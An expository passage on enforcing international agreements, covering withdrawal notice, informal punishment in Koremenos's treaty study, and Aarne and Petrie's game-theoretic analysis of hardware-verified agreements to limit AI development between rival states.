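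Compensation is also impractical in war. An importing country can compensate its trading partner, but a government that bombs its enemy's cities can hardly offer compensation and expect the rule to resume. A notice period is easier to arrange. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In 1961 the Soviet Union conducted its first test two days after announcing that it would resume testing. Three months' notice would have given the Americans time to prepare and reduced the Soviet lead, but Khrushchev wanted to shock his opponents and might have ignored the requirement.

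### Punishment that nobody wrote down

States can be punished for breaking an agreement even if it has no penalty clause. In a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, Koremenos (2012), *What's Left Out and Why?*, found that only 77, or 33%, provide for punishing violators. The share is 46% among economic agreements but 17% among security agreements, even though she counted the right to complain to the UN Security Council as a form of punishment. Six agreements offer help to states that have trouble complying, and one offers a reward.

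Koremenos argues that states often leave punishment out of agreements on purpose. The International Coffee Agreements, which began in the 1960s, specified penalties in detail. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, specifies none, although a state could gain far more by cheating on it. In her view, the members understand that punishment may follow anyway.

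To find other cases, Koremenos built a statistical model that predicts which agreements should need punishment provisions, then looked at those that lack them. The published version of the article, *What's left out and why?*, reports that these agreements tend to have members with different kinds of government and unequal military power. Strong states may want to decide case by case whom to punish, and would find it awkward to put that in writing. But a missing provision doesn't show whether governments silently agreed to punish cheats or failed to agree on punishment. Koremenos treats the agreements as candidates for informal enforcement and supports that interpretation with case studies.

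In the worked example, sanctions could impose the further loss of 4 needed for the rule to hold in the crisis. If the potential violator sees only an even chance of sanctions, the loss from them must be 8. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but North Korea has not disarmed.

States can punish each other informally without a binding rule. The American threat of sanctions in 2015 helped produce China's non-binding pledge on commercial espionage, although the pledge did not mention the threat.

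### Verifying AI agreements in hardware

Governments that wanted to limit AI development would find compliance especially hard to verify, because a forbidden training run can look like any other work in a data centre. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips, discuss a proposal for manufacturers to seal each chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor. The second processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing, or block uses that an agreement prohibited.

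Aarne and Petrie use a small model to ask whether two rival powers would keep such an agreement. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each. If either defects, an unrestricted race follows, which may end in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Otherwise one side wins and the other gets 0. Call the value of winning W, the chance of catastrophe r and the first defector's chance of winning w, provided there is no catastrophe. A government does better to keep the agreement if

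W × (1 − r) × w < 1.

The paper's main example combines three conditions: winning is worth at most 1.5 times the present balance, the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, and the first defector wins less than about 75% of the time (the exact limit is 74%). The main text gives the first condition as "at least" 1.5 times, but the appendix uses "at most". The appendix must be right, because a government that values victory more has more reason to defect. The table applies the formula to other values.

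| Value of winning | No risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | One-in-three risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 37% | 50% |

Each percentage is the chance of winning above which a government would defect. The perceived risk of catastrophe has a fairly small effect on this limit. At a value of 1.5, removing a 10% risk lowers the limit only from 74% to 67%, while keeping the risk and raising the value of winning to 2 lowers it to 56%. At a value of 3 and a risk of 10%, a government would defect even if fast detection cut its chance of winning to 50%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge how sensitive the limit is to the value of winning. They note that a state that valued territory and resources in simple proportion to their amount might put that value anywhere from 2 to 10, so 1.5 already assumes that governments are fairly content with what they have.

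They based the 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers. The median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because the survey did not assume an unrestricted race. But leaders act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be much lower.

The model also assigns the same value to losing the race as to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer conquest by other people to destruction by AI. If losing is worth 0.3, the limit in their main example falls from 74% to 68%, because a failed gamble is less bad.

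A further assumption is that each government trusts the other to stay in the agreement. Suppose that each has an even chance of winning if both defect at once. With a value of 1.5, a 10% risk and a 70% chance of winning for a lone defector, a government should keep the agreement only if it thinks the other is less than 17% likely to defect. If faster detection cuts the lone defector's chance of winning to 60%, that threshold rises to 58%. Verification may therefore help mainly by reassuring governments that don't want to defect but fear that their rival will.

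The hardware would detect large-scale cheating more reliably than small-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine one finished device in a thousand. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad device if an attacker slipped in 1,000 bad devices, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. Training a large model in secret would take many compromised chips, so inspectors would be more likely to catch it than the theft of a finished model, which might take only one.

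Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that only verify what chips do from agreements that require chips to block forbidden work. If the chips block forbidden work, a state that secretly found a way around the block could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. If the chips' use is only verified, the rivals can abandon the agreement as soon as they discover a breach, which leaves the first defector with a smaller lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, although its collapse could start an extremely rapid race because every chip could immediately be put to any use.
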